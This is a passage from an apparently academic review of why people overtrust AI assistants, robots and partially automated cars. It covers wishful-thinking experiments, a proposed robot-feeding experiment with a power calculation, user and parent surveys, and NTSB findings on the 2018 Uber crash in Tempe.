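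Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, compared participants' belief that AI solutions were correct with their ability to verify them. All 23 participants used ChatGPT. Their belief exceeded their ability to verify by up to 16.8 percentage points and the solutions' actual correctness by up to 80.8 points. The shortfall in verification was larger for more complex problems.

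The gap between belief and correctness can widen without any change in belief, so a wider gap is not enough to conclude that people believe more when they are less able to check. Suppose people expect ChatGPT to be right 85 per cent of the time whatever the problem, and it is right on about 95 per cent of simple problems and 5 per cent of complex ones. They then underestimate it by about 10 points on simple problems and overestimate it by about 80 on complex ones. Huemmer and colleagues also used a small sample from the community of one university campus and did not test whether the gaps could be due to chance.

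### Rejecting good advice to look independent

People can also rely less on a machine for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people identify objects in 50 blurred pictures, choosing from 16 categories. After each first answer, an image-recognition AI (not a robot or a text-based assistant) recommended a category, and participants could switch to it. Almog told all of them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. Their own first answers were right less than half the time. One randomly drawn picture decided whether they won a 5-dollar bonus.

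Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won. Half of the participants knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare this with the average. These participants switched to the AI's answer in 39.5 per cent of all rounds, compared with 44 per cent for the others. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for the others. Their final answers were right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for the others.

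That difference in accuracy cost them about 14 cents each in expected bonus, so they gave up very little to look less dependent on the AI. They were also more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 people against 27).

Since both groups had heard the same accuracy figure, the simplest explanation is that expecting a review changed what people did but not what they believed. However, Almog did not ask how accurate they thought the AI was, and an overall figure of 85 per cent leaves room for doubt about any single picture. People who wanted to keep their own answers could have persuaded themselves that they were right about a particular picture. Fewer people in the group expecting a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the recommendations (38 against 55), which suggests that some of them knew they had rejected good advice.

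The table lists what each study varied and measured. "Belief" includes trust and confidence as well as perceived reliability.

| Study and system | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, simulated AI on a screen | Difficulty of mazes and explanations, size of bonus | Reliance; belief too, but without reporting it | More reliance on wrong answers when checking was harder or paid less |
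| Guo and colleagues, robot arm | Difficulty of seeing the blocks | Belief | More trust after the hardest task, which also went better |
| Patton, automation in simulated tasks | Workload and difficulty | Both | More use when trust was high relative to self-confidence; difficulty mattered only sometimes |
| Cymek and colleagues, robot | Searching alone or after a robot | Defects found (an indirect sign of reliance) and self-rated effort | Fewer defects found after the robot, though people rated their effort as high |
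| Yu and colleagues, text-based chatbot | Earlier use of the chatbot, difficulty of jobs | Both, but belief about time and effort saved | Overestimated time savings; use led to more use |
| Yazan and colleagues, text-based chatbot | Correctness of answers, warmth of the chatbot | Both | Checking depended mainly on earlier attitudes |
| O'Brien and colleagues, AI coding assistants | Nothing (survey) | Both, as reported by users | Confidence had no reliable link to the checks reported |
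| Huemmer and colleagues, text-based chatbot | Complexity of problems | Belief and ability to verify | Belief exceeded both correctness and the ability to prove it |
| Almog, image-recognition AI | Whether someone would review AI use | Reliance | Less reliance, though everyone had heard the same accuracy figure |

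## Experiments that isolate the wish, and the robot experiment still missing

When researchers made a machine harder to check, they usually also changed how many of its mistakes people noticed, or did not report what people believed about it. Other researchers have separated wishes from evidence more cleanly, though mostly in experiments without machines. They gave people a reason to want something to be true, kept the evidence the same and paid for accurate answers.

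### Patterns that meant a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants in an Amsterdam laboratory had one wrist connected to a device that gave mild electric shocks. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. One tilt, sometimes left and sometimes right, meant a one in three chance of a shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shocks, so they had no practical reason to report anything other than what they had seen.

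Participants recognised 72.3 per cent of the harmless patterns and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. The researchers measure wishful thinking by this gap, since people who dread a shock may persuade themselves that they saw the harmless pattern. The other four experiments took place online, with money at stake instead of shocks.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
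|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50, or failing to gain it | 14 for losses, −5 for gains |

Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. If both kinds appeared equally often, participants reported a harmless pattern about 54 per cent of the time instead of 50.

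The gap does not seem to depend on participants thinking that naming the harmless pattern would protect them. Afterwards, 81 per cent correctly said that their answers had no influence on the losses, and their gap was about as large as everyone else's (8.3 against 9.7 points). Carelessness caused by fear also seems unlikely to explain the gap. If fear had made people careless, they should have done better when nothing was at stake than on the harmless and threatening patterns combined, but they did only slightly better in one experiment and no better in another.

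The gap was wider when the patterns were harder to judge. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest tilts and 2.4 for the easiest. This suggests that a wish influences an owner's judgment of a robot more when the robot's record is short or unclear than when the owner has a complete list of its failures.

Paying more for correct answers had little effect. The larger bonus was between 20 and 200 times the smaller one, and when it was on offer people took longer and said they concentrated harder. In the first three experiments, this neither made them more accurate nor narrowed the gap. In the second experiment, participants recognised 60.3 per cent of threatening patterns when a correct answer could earn them £8, compared with 71.2 per cent of patterns when they had nothing to lose. The difference cost each of them about 87 pence in expected bonus.

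The dots were an exception, because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count them. Among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted, the gap was smaller with the larger bonus, which gave them a reason to collect better evidence. The 9 per cent who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and had no significant gap.

These results are awkward for the idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against its cost. Engelmann and colleagues started from a model of that kind, in which

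gap = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*).

*σ* is how strongly a person feels dread, *q* is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, *Z* is how bad the shock is, *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is the mental effort of self-deception, which rises with the clarity of the evidence. The gap should therefore shrink when the prize is larger or the evidence is clearer, and grow when the threat is worse. Only the prediction about clarity held throughout. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that self-deception may take no effort up to a limit set by the evidence, and be impossible beyond it.

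The last experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the other pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. When the pattern was bad news, people facing losses were about 14 points less accurate, while those hoping for gains were about 5 points more accurate. The gains group may have been hedging, since correctly reporting bad news at least gave them a chance of the accuracy bonus. Earlier experiments mostly used gains, which could explain their mixed results.

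The traveller with the feeding robot fears losing her cat, so these results make it plausible that dread raises her confidence in the robot. They are weaker evidence about the attraction of a safari, because a safari is a gain. Engelmann's participants also could do nothing to prevent a shock, while she can go and check. The researchers leave open whether people would engage in less wishful thinking if they could pay to avert the bad outcome.

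### News from an unknown source

A person who trusts good news about her robot more than bad news may have sound reasons, because the good news may fit everything she has seen so far. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to remove this ambiguity. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They answered each question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

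Each participant then read a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random, one of which always told the truth while the other always lied. Participants stated the probability that the message came from the truthful source, and could earn the most by answering honestly.

Suppose a participant guesses 50 murders per million people, meaning she thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 50 as below it. She should then expect truthful and lying sources alike to send "higher" as often as "lower". She can't learn from the message whether its source is truthful, so she should give the same answer whichever message she receives. This holds even if she is badly informed or slow to change her mind, because the message is tailored to her own guess.

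Participants nevertheless thought that a message that favoured their political party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that did not. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was in between. The gap was larger among stronger partisans, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

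The same test would work for a robot. An owner might guess that her robot will fail at 60 of its next 1,000 feedings, and then read that the true number is lower. If checking the robot is tedious, she has an extra motive to believe this. Owners with an easy check may also trust good news more than bad, because everyone would like their robot to work. If the gap in trust between good and bad news were 10 points with a tedious check and 6 with an easy one, only the 4-point difference would be due to the tedium.

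This measures how people judge news about the robot, which is only indirect evidence of what they think of the robot itself. Thaler had half of his participants guess the answer again after the message. A robot experiment could do the same with the robot's reliability to see whether people's estimates change.

### Learning the stake before or after the evidence

Another way to isolate a wish is to vary when people learn what they stand to gain. Two owners might watch the same robot do the same 40 feedings. One knows from the start that checking on the robot would mean a long drive, and the other learns this only after the feedings are over.

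The prospect of the drive can influence how the first owner watches the clips. If she can't tell whether any food landed in the bowl, she may count the clip as a success. The second owner has no reason to favour either reading while she watches. If the prospect of the drive raises only the first owner's estimate, her wish probably affected how she took in the evidence. If it raises both estimates equally, the wish more likely affected what the owners remembered or how they summed up the evidence.

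An owner who knows about the drive beforehand may also pay closer attention, because her decision will matter more to her. That would be sensible and should make her estimate more accurate, so it would not explain why such owners overestimate the robot on average.

### Reading a table about self-driving cars

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments that tested motivated reasoning about machines, with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Participants read small tables of invented results and chose which of two options had performed better. The tables compared AI with human staff at issuing parking permits, self-driving cars with conventional ones, and AI with psychiatrists at predicting whether prisoners would reoffend.

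In one table, conventional cars had 75 dangerous incidents in 298 test drives and self-driving cars had 21 in 128. The self-driving cars were safer, with incidents on 16 per cent of drives against 25 per cent. This is easy to get wrong because the conventional cars also completed more drives without an incident (223 against 107). Other participants saw the figures swapped, so that conventional cars were safer. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Automobile A" and "Automobile B".

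People read the tables better when the correct answer agreed with their attitude to AI. For parking permits, those whose attitude strongly agreed with the answer were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get it right, and those whose attitude strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern for cars was similar. With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference, so enthusiasts and sceptics did not simply differ in their ability to read tables. Views on whether the state should regulate AI had a much less consistent effect.

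This is good evidence that people misread performance figures for machines in line with their attitudes, but an attitude is a different motive from wanting to avoid a chore. Someone who dislikes AI may want to be proved right about it. If she also hates driving to the village and wants the afternoon off, the two motives would pull her estimate of a robot in opposite directions.

Attitudes are also harder to study than a chore, which researchers can assign by coin toss. Hemesath and Tepe randomly assigned the tables but could only measure participants' attitudes, which may reflect experience with technology or trust in institutions. Someone with long experience of unreliable software has a reason to doubt a table that shows AI performing better. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have treated the data as a signal of uncertain quality, which would make giving it less weight less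 irrational.

### How close recent studies come

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary the burden of checking a robot or automated vehicle while holding its record constant and rewarding belief reports. Several come close in one respect. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the relevant belief, perceived reliability, but varied the kind of failure people saw, which changes the evidence. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined how an automated driving system's reliability and the way it is described affect trust. Neither study varied how much people wanted the machine to be reliable.

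In a study by Wang and colleagues, a healthcare robot contradicted a user's memory. The researchers suggest that people may have followed the robot out of "cognitive laziness", since accepting an instruction is easier than questioning it. They did not vary how easy it was for different participants to question the instruction.

Research on software has similar gaps. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants spent 160 rounds with an AI that predicted whether people were over 21. They estimated its accuracy only at the end, and they were not rewarded for being right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who thought an AI was more accurate handed more decisions to it. In motivated belief revision, wanting to rely on the AI would instead lead people to believe in it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically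 models workers who overestimate an AI and rely on it too much, but it assumes the overestimate without explaining it.

### The missing experiment, step by step

The methods described so far can be combined into one experiment with a feeding robot.

1. **The record.** Everyone watches the same 40 short clips, in which the robot fills the bowl 36 times and fails four times. Nobody can replay them, and the camera angle makes some hard to judge.
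2. **The stake.** Each participant receives 10 euros, and loses it if the robot fails at its next feeding and nobody has checked.
3. **The burden.** A coin toss decides whether a check takes one click or ten minutes of copying out random letters. Participants know about the toss, so they cannot infer anything about the robot from the burden.
4. **The timing.** Half of the participants learn the result of the toss before the clips, and half afterwards.
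5. **The first report.** Participants state the probability that the robot will succeed, with a reward for honesty.
6. **The choice.** They decide whether to check.
7. **The second report.** They state the probability again before anyone carries out a check, so that nobody has new evidence.
8. **The groups without a choice.** Some participants hear before their first report that nobody will check their robot. Half of them have 10 euros at stake like everyone else, and half have nothing to lose.

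Several of these details follow from Engelmann's results. The clips should be somewhat ambiguous, because wishes influenced beliefs more when patterns were hard to judge. Participants shouldn't have time to count failures, since counting the dots largely removed the bias. The stake should be a loss, and the easy check should take almost no effort. The size of the threatened loss had no clear effect in the pattern experiments, so comparing a five-minute chore with a ten-minute one might find no difference even if chores do affect beliefs.

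The rule for rewarding reports needs some care. In the shock experiment, Engelmann and colleagues used one that favours honest reports whether or not people like taking risks. In the robot experiment, a participant would state the probability that the robot will succeed, say 80 per cent, and a computer would draw a number between 0 and 100. If the number is 80 or lower, she wins a prize when the robot succeeds. If it is higher, she enters a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the same prize. Suppose she believes 80 but says 95, and the computer draws 90. Her prize now depends on the robot, which she thinks has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, but an honest answer would have given her a 90 per cent chance of winning.

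Small exaggerations cost very little under this rule. On average, an exaggeration of *d* loses *d*²/2 of the prize. With a 10-euro prize, overstating the probability by 20 points costs 20 cents, but overstating it by 5 points costs just over 1 cent. Participants might accept such a small loss to justify having skipped a check. Adding Thaler's test would help, because someone who wants to look consistent has less reason to distort an answer about where a message came from.

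Rewarding participants for reporting their beliefs can also change the choice those reports are meant to explain. To avoid this, *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) requires that honesty earn the most and that the reward not change which action is best. In the robot experiment, a participant who skips the check could hedge by reporting a low probability of success, to win something if the robot fails. The experimenters could reduce this temptation by basing the reward on a different feeding by the same robot.

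Recording both the reports and the choice would also be useful. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* that advice influenced people's guesses regardless of what they believed about its quality.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different patterns in the two reports and in the groups without a choice.

| Explanation | First report | Change after skipping the check | Groups without a choice |
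|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the record | Same with either burden | None | Same as the others |
| Chosen belief (Akerlof and Dickens) | Higher with the burdensome check | Little | High if money is at stake, because the belief cannot lead to a worse decision |
| Classical dissonance or self-perception | Same with either burden | Rises, more after an easy check | No rise |
| Wishful thinking from fear of loss alone | Too high with either burden | Little | Too high only if money is at stake |

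The first report is the most informative about convenience, because participants give it before they have done anything they might need to justify. Some will already have decided, though, and may have started to justify their choice. The second report is harder to interpret, because people who skip an easy check differ from those who skip a tedious one. The groups without a choice help with this problem, because participants were assigned to them at random.

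The experiment could also show whether people overtrust the robot. If its later feedings succeed 90 per cent of the time, as in the clips, average estimates of 95 per cent with the burdensome check and 90 per cent with the easy one would be evidence of motivated overtrust. Averages of 85 and 80 per cent would not, because both are below the robot's actual success rate.

### How many people it would take

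Estimates of a probability vary a lot from person to person. Suppose that their standard deviation is 20 percentage points, and that the burdensome check raises the average by 5. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Comparing the two burdens would therefore take about 502 people. An experiment the size of Ullrich's, with 110 people split into two groups of 55, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

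A five-point difference may be optimistic. The 8.3-point gap in the pattern experiments is between people's accuracy when a wish pulled them towards the right answer and their accuracy when it pulled them away, so the wish shifted accuracy by only about 4 points in each direction. In the robot experiment, both groups would want the robot to succeed, one just more than the other. Detecting a 4-point difference takes 392 people per group, and a 2-point difference takes 1,568.

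It is even harder to test whether the burden matters more when people learn of it before the clips, because that means comparing two effects. To detect a 5-point difference between them, the researchers would need about 502 people in each of four groups, or roughly 2,000 in all.

Researchers could use fewer participants by having each person judge two robots with equally good records, one easy to check and one burdensome. If the two estimates correlated at 0.5 across people, about 126 participants would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of the burden. However, people who see both versions are more likely to guess the experiment's purpose and may adjust their answers accordingly.

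## What users report, and what accident records show

For now, most evidence about trust in real machines comes from the people who use them and from crash investigations. Users can report discomfort, hope and doubt that an observer would miss, and a car's data recorder can time a driver's actions to the second. But both sources are selective, because users mostly choose their own machines and investigators only study cases where something has gone wrong.

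### Measuring discomfort

According to dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable before they change a belief, so a direct test has to measure that discomfort. Levin, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Dissonance as a Measure of Reactions to Human-Robot Interaction*, tried out a short questionnaire to do this. In a simulated disaster, 34 people assessed the injuries of medical mannequins. Fifteen followed instructions from a robot in the room, and 19 followed instructions from a person on a walkie-talkie. Afterwards they rated six statements from 1 to 7, including "Sometimes I was uncomfortable answering these questions" and "I was always certain about my responses", which was scored in reverse.

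People who had worked with the robot averaged 3.9, compared with 3.1 for the others. The researchers ran all the sessions with a human partner first instead of assigning people at random, but the difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, education and experience.

They also measured whether participants thought of machines as having goals. In one question, a computer has acted on a toy duck and ignored a toy truck, and the two toys then swap places. Some participants may expect the computer to act on the duck again, in its new place, which assumes that the duck was its goal. The researchers call this an intentional prediction. A participant who expects the computer to return to the old place, where the truck now is, assumes that it follows a fixed routine.

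In *Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency*, Levin, Steger and colleagues used the same two measures in two experiments with 73 students. In the first, students watched a video in which an actor described a robot as either a curious being with its own goals or a programmed device. In the second, half of the students first wrote about human and computer intelligence and about living and non-living things. The table shows how closely dissonance was associated with intentional predictions for computers in each group.

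| Group | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with a robot | 15 | −0.57 |
| Worked with a person | 19 | 0.14 |
| Saw a robot described as having goals | 19 | 0.64 |
| Saw a robot described as a device | 18 | −0.09 |
| Wrote about intelligence and living things | 18 | 0.58 |
| Wrote nothing first | 18 | 0.17 |

Dissonance correlated significantly with predictions in only one group of each experiment. In two of these groups, people who felt more uncomfortable made more intentional predictions, and in the third they made fewer. Levin and colleagues suggest that working directly with a limited robot is disappointing, while watching one from a distance leaves more to the imagination. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the groups were very small. With 15 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.57 runs from about −0.84 to −0.08, and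 the difference between the correlations of 0.58 and 0.17 in the last experiment could easily be due to chance.

None of these correlations involved the robot participants had just met. The researchers think people can adjust their idea of computers in general more freely because they can pick whichever examples suit them. If so, an owner who has watched her robot for months would find it harder to form a convenient belief about it than someone judging robots in general.

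### Belief in a mind and belief in reliability

In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) studied larger groups online. In the first of two experiments, 122 people wrote a few sentences on why someone might, or might not, believe in God. The researchers hoped that arguing against a common belief would create dissonance. Participants then watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys and discovers a small robot holding them. They rated statements about the robot, such as that it "has intentions" or "has consciousness", and filled in the dissonance questionnaire.

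People who reported more dissonance attributed more of a mind to the robot. Each additional standard deviation of dissonance was associated with mind ratings about 0.3 standard deviations higher. However, the essay topic did not affect dissonance, so the researchers had not created the discomfort they measured, and people prone to it may differ from others in many ways.

The second experiment, with 115 people, added essays about whether baseball is America's national sport, and measured dissonance three times. People who felt more discomfort about the essay or about the robot rated the robot's mind higher. Discomfort over the previous days and weeks had no such association, so the link is less likely to come from a generally anxious temperament. Participants reported their discomfort about the essay before they saw the robot, so thinking about the robot's mind cannot have caused that discomfort.

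A simpler explanation is that some people avoid strong answers. The average mind rating was 3.1 on the seven-point scale, and average dissonance was about 2.9 after both the essay and the video. Someone who tends to choose the middle of a scale would score above average on both, which would produce a link without any mental conflict. The questionnaire about the previous weeks averaged 4.1, so the same habit would not have raised anyone's score on it, and this explanation would also predict no link there.

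Even if dissonance leads people to see minds in machines, believing that a machine has a mind is different from believing that it works. Most people expect a dishwasher to wash the dishes without thinking it has a mind. Neither Levin's group nor Baker and colleagues asked how often the robot would do its task correctly. The closest result is from the simulated disaster, where participants with a robot partner trusted it less than other participants trusted a human partner. A combined rating of trust and clarity did not predict how much dissonance people felt.

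The questionnaire also misses the conflict that matters most for overtrust. Its statements are about whether participants found their answers in an experiment uncomfortable, uncertain or inconsistent. A traveller who feels guilty about leaving her cat with an unchecked robot might still answer every question about the robot with ease. To measure her dissonance, researchers would have to ask her, soon after she left, how she feels about the unchecked robot.

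### Promises from a robot that keeps making mistakes

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, base their theory of trust in robots on cognitive dissonance. They reason that people who like working with robots feel a conflict when a robot makes a mistake. If the robot promises to improve or explains what happened, they can easily keep their good opinion of it. An apology admits the fault, and a denial makes the robot look dishonest as well as faulty, so both should make the conflict worse. Promises and explanations should therefore work best for people with a positive attitude.

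They tested this with 100 people in a virtual warehouse, where a robot fetched ten boxes and the participant compared serial numbers before approving each one. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. After each mistake, it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to do better or said nothing. Each participant got the same type of response every time, with 20 people in each of the five groups. Participants rated their attitude to working with robots beforehand, and their trust just before and just after each mistake.

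Attitude made no significant difference to how well the robot's responses worked after the first or third mistake. After the second, people with a more positive attitude lost less trust if the robot made a promise. People with a negative attitude seem to have lost more trust after a promise than after any other response. Explanations did not show the predicted pattern, so the theory's prediction held for only one of the two responses, and after only one of the three mistakes. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people were still deciding how much to trust the robot at the first mistake and were reconsidering at the third, but they had not predicted this.

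The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure dissonance, and the result for promises could also be explained without it. Someone who has had good experiences with machines may honestly think that a robot that promises to improve has probably been programmed to learn, while a sceptic may take the promise for a recorded message. Their different expectations would lead them to different conclusions without either needing to feel uncomfortable.

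After its first mistake, the robot promised to "do better next time and get the right box". It got the next two boxes right and then brought another wrong one. A person who likes robots could count the promise as kept and accept it again. That would be a generous reading of an ambiguous record, and it could well be motivated. But participants brought their attitudes to robots with them, as they did their attitudes to AI in Hemesath and Tepe's experiments, so liking robots could reflect experience as well as a wish. Participants could also check the robot's work easily, because the correct number was on a screen in front of them, so they had little to gain from believing that it needed no supervision.

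### Parents who hope that a device will help

A parent of a child with a movement disability has a much stronger reason to want a robot to work. In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed 97 such parents about exoskeletons, wearable robots that help people move.

The main question was how much parents would trust their child, wearing an exoskeleton, "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs". Fifty-three per cent said they would typically trust the child, and 9 per cent said they would trust the child completely. Another 22 per cent would trust the child despite some concern, and 16 per cent were somewhat or very concerned. At the time, exoskeletons could help only with slow walking under controlled conditions, and the manufacturer of one model warned against using it on stairs.

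The question was about trust in the child, so a parent might have answered that her daughter is sensible and would stay off the stairs. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge the wording but argue that the answers indicate how parents see the child and the machine together. They think parents may accept greater risks for the two together than for the child alone. The survey had no question about the child alone, so it cannot show whether the exoskeleton raised or lowered parents' trust.

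The other main finding comes from a question about what children would try to do in an exoskeleton. Parents could tick several activities, and 83 ticked walking, 59 running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. The researchers point out that 102 of these 185 answers, or 55 per cent, were activities that exoskeletons are not designed for or that would put the child at significant risk. But a father who worries that his son will try to run would tick the same box as one who thinks running is safe. In the open questions, most parents did express concern about safety, and one feared that the device would give her daughter "false confidence".

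The researchers advertised the survey in Facebook groups and collected all the answers in two days. The respondents were unusual. About two thirds of the parents had an advanced degree, three quarters were fathers, and 75 per cent said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high figure for an expensive device that children mostly use in clinics. The survey was anonymous, and the researchers could not rule out that some people answered more than once.

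Nobody measured how much these parents hoped for, so the survey offers no direct evidence that hope led to overtrust. A better test would be to ask parents to estimate the probability that a child will fall when using the device on stairs, and compare the estimates of families who have much to gain from it with those of families who have little. A comparison with clinicians, who know the devices but do not have a child of their own in one, would be harder to interpret, because clinicians might be more cautious simply from having treated more injuries or seen more severely disabled children. Showing parents and clinicians the same record of falls would partly solve this problem.

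### Drivers and their theories about the car

Cars are probably the machines that most people could overtrust today. According to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, about 28 per cent of newly registered vehicles worldwide had partial automation in 2024. Such a system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Checking the system this way takes effort on every trip, so drivers have a lasting motive to believe that it is unnecessary.

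For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partially automated cars, 12 of whom had Teslas, about how they explain what their cars do. Many had developed folk theories, or informal explanations based on experience. One driver said his car had swerved to avoid a deer but drove straight through large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded the car avoids only things that look like a cone. A third thought the car stopped at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond.

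These drivers had clearly noticed their cars' failures. One of them turned the system off in busy tourist areas, where he expected it to work poorly. This is calibrated trust if the drivers' folk theories are correct. But a driver cannot easily test such a theory, and a wrong one can lead her to trust the car in situations it can't handle. For example, someone who has concluded from one encounter with a deer that her car recognises animals may relax on a forest road.

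Professional test drivers seem to be wary too. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who are paid to supervise automated vehicles. These drivers often braked or took over early because they had learned not to rely on the software. They have as much reason as anyone to find supervision tedious, and so to want to believe the software doesn't need it. But their job is to intervene, and they see many failures, either of which could make them less likely to believe it.

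Results were more mixed in a larger study of private owners. Mukherjee and colleagues summarise 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues conducted with users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Interviewees said the car's check for hands on the wheel was easy to get round or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules for using the system, while others used it in unsafe places because they lacked experience or did not know its limits. Unlike the second group, those who knowingly broke the rules were not necessarily mistaken about the car. A driver who defeats a safety check on purpose may have persuaded herself that it is pointless, or may know the risk and accept it.

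Relying on the car can be sensible even for someone with serious doubts about it. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe how Max Paul Franklin had a heart attack and let Full Self-Driving take him 13 miles to an emergency room. He would have had good reason to do this even if he thought the software might well make a mistake, because driving himself could have been more dangerous. Stories like this also spread because they end well, so people are less likely to hear from a driver who made the same choice and crashed.

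### Owners, successes and product names

People who agree to be interviewed about their cars are not typical drivers. Perry and Ammari recruited through social media and at charging stations, and accepted only people who had driven their car for at least six months. An owner who became frightened in the second month and sold the car could not take part. If owners with a low opinion of the system sell early, the average opinion among the remaining owners will rise, even if nobody changes their mind.

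Suppose 100 people buy a car. Twenty of them estimate that it will get through 70 per cent of trips without needing help, and the other 80 estimate 95 per cent, so the average estimate is 90 per cent. If the 20 sceptics sell their cars, the average among the remaining owners is 95 per cent. A researcher who compared new buyers with long-term owners might conclude that ownership makes people 5 percentage points more confident, even though nobody's estimate had changed.

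Trust can also lead to ownership, ownership can lead to trust, or both can happen at once. People who believe in automation are more likely to pay for it. Once they have paid, they could come to think more highly of it to justify the purchase, as dissonance theory would predict. They also gain experience with it, and *Driver Adaptation* points out that a system that needs help only occasionally may gain more and more trust. Trust can grow through experience in this way even in people who have no wish to believe in the system.

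High confidence based on experience can be accurate. If a car needs help on one trip in 1,000, its owner is right to be 99.9 per cent confident that it will manage the next trip. But if she makes 500 trips a year and never watches the road, she has a 39 per cent chance of facing at least one failure unprepared in a year. She may be treating a small risk per trip as a small risk per year, and an interviewer who asks only whether she trusts the car would not discover this.

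Researchers could separate the effect of buying a car from the effect of driving it by questioning buyers twice before they drive it, once just before they sign the contract and once just before delivery. A rise in confidence would point to the purchase itself, though not conclusively, because people who have ordered a car also read more about it and may prefer the favourable reviews. A comparison group of people who had decided to buy but could not yet order would help.

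Product names are another source of overtrust. Mukherjee and colleagues use Dixon's term "autonowashing" for marketing that makes a driver-assistance system appear more autonomous than it is, and they argue that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled drivers about what the cars can do. A buyer who takes such a name literally may overtrust the car because she has been given false information, even if she has no wish to stop paying attention. Similarly, students at the Harvard dormitory took a robot with a company logo for a delivery robot.

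A misleading name could also give drivers an excuse to believe something they already want to believe about the system. If so, the name should influence someone with a two-hour commute more than someone who drives ten minutes to work. The interviews are not enough to test this, because long-distance commuters also use the system more and see more of its successes. Experimenters could test it by describing the same system under a modest or an ambitious name, and randomly telling participants that they would have to supervise it for five minutes or for an hour.

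### What investigators could establish after two crashes

Crash investigators do not have to rely on what users choose to remember. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes that happened within a week of each other in March 2018. In Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

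The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. A camera facing the employee showed that she had been looking down and looked back at the road only about a second before the collision. She told investigators that she had been watching the test system's display, but phone records showed that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that this was the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

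These records show where the employee was looking and for how long, but not what she expected of the car, so they cannot distinguish overtrust from complacency. She may have persuaded herself that the car could drive safely without her because she wanted to watch a programme. She may equally have learned from many uneventful trips that it usually did, or acted out of boredom without considering the question.

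Her statement about the display also shows why explanations given after an accident need caution. A person who faces blame has a strong reason to describe her conduct favourably, and may come to believe her own description. A driver who says after a crash, "I was sure that the car would stop", may be reporting what she thought at the time or a belief she formed later to make sense of what she did.

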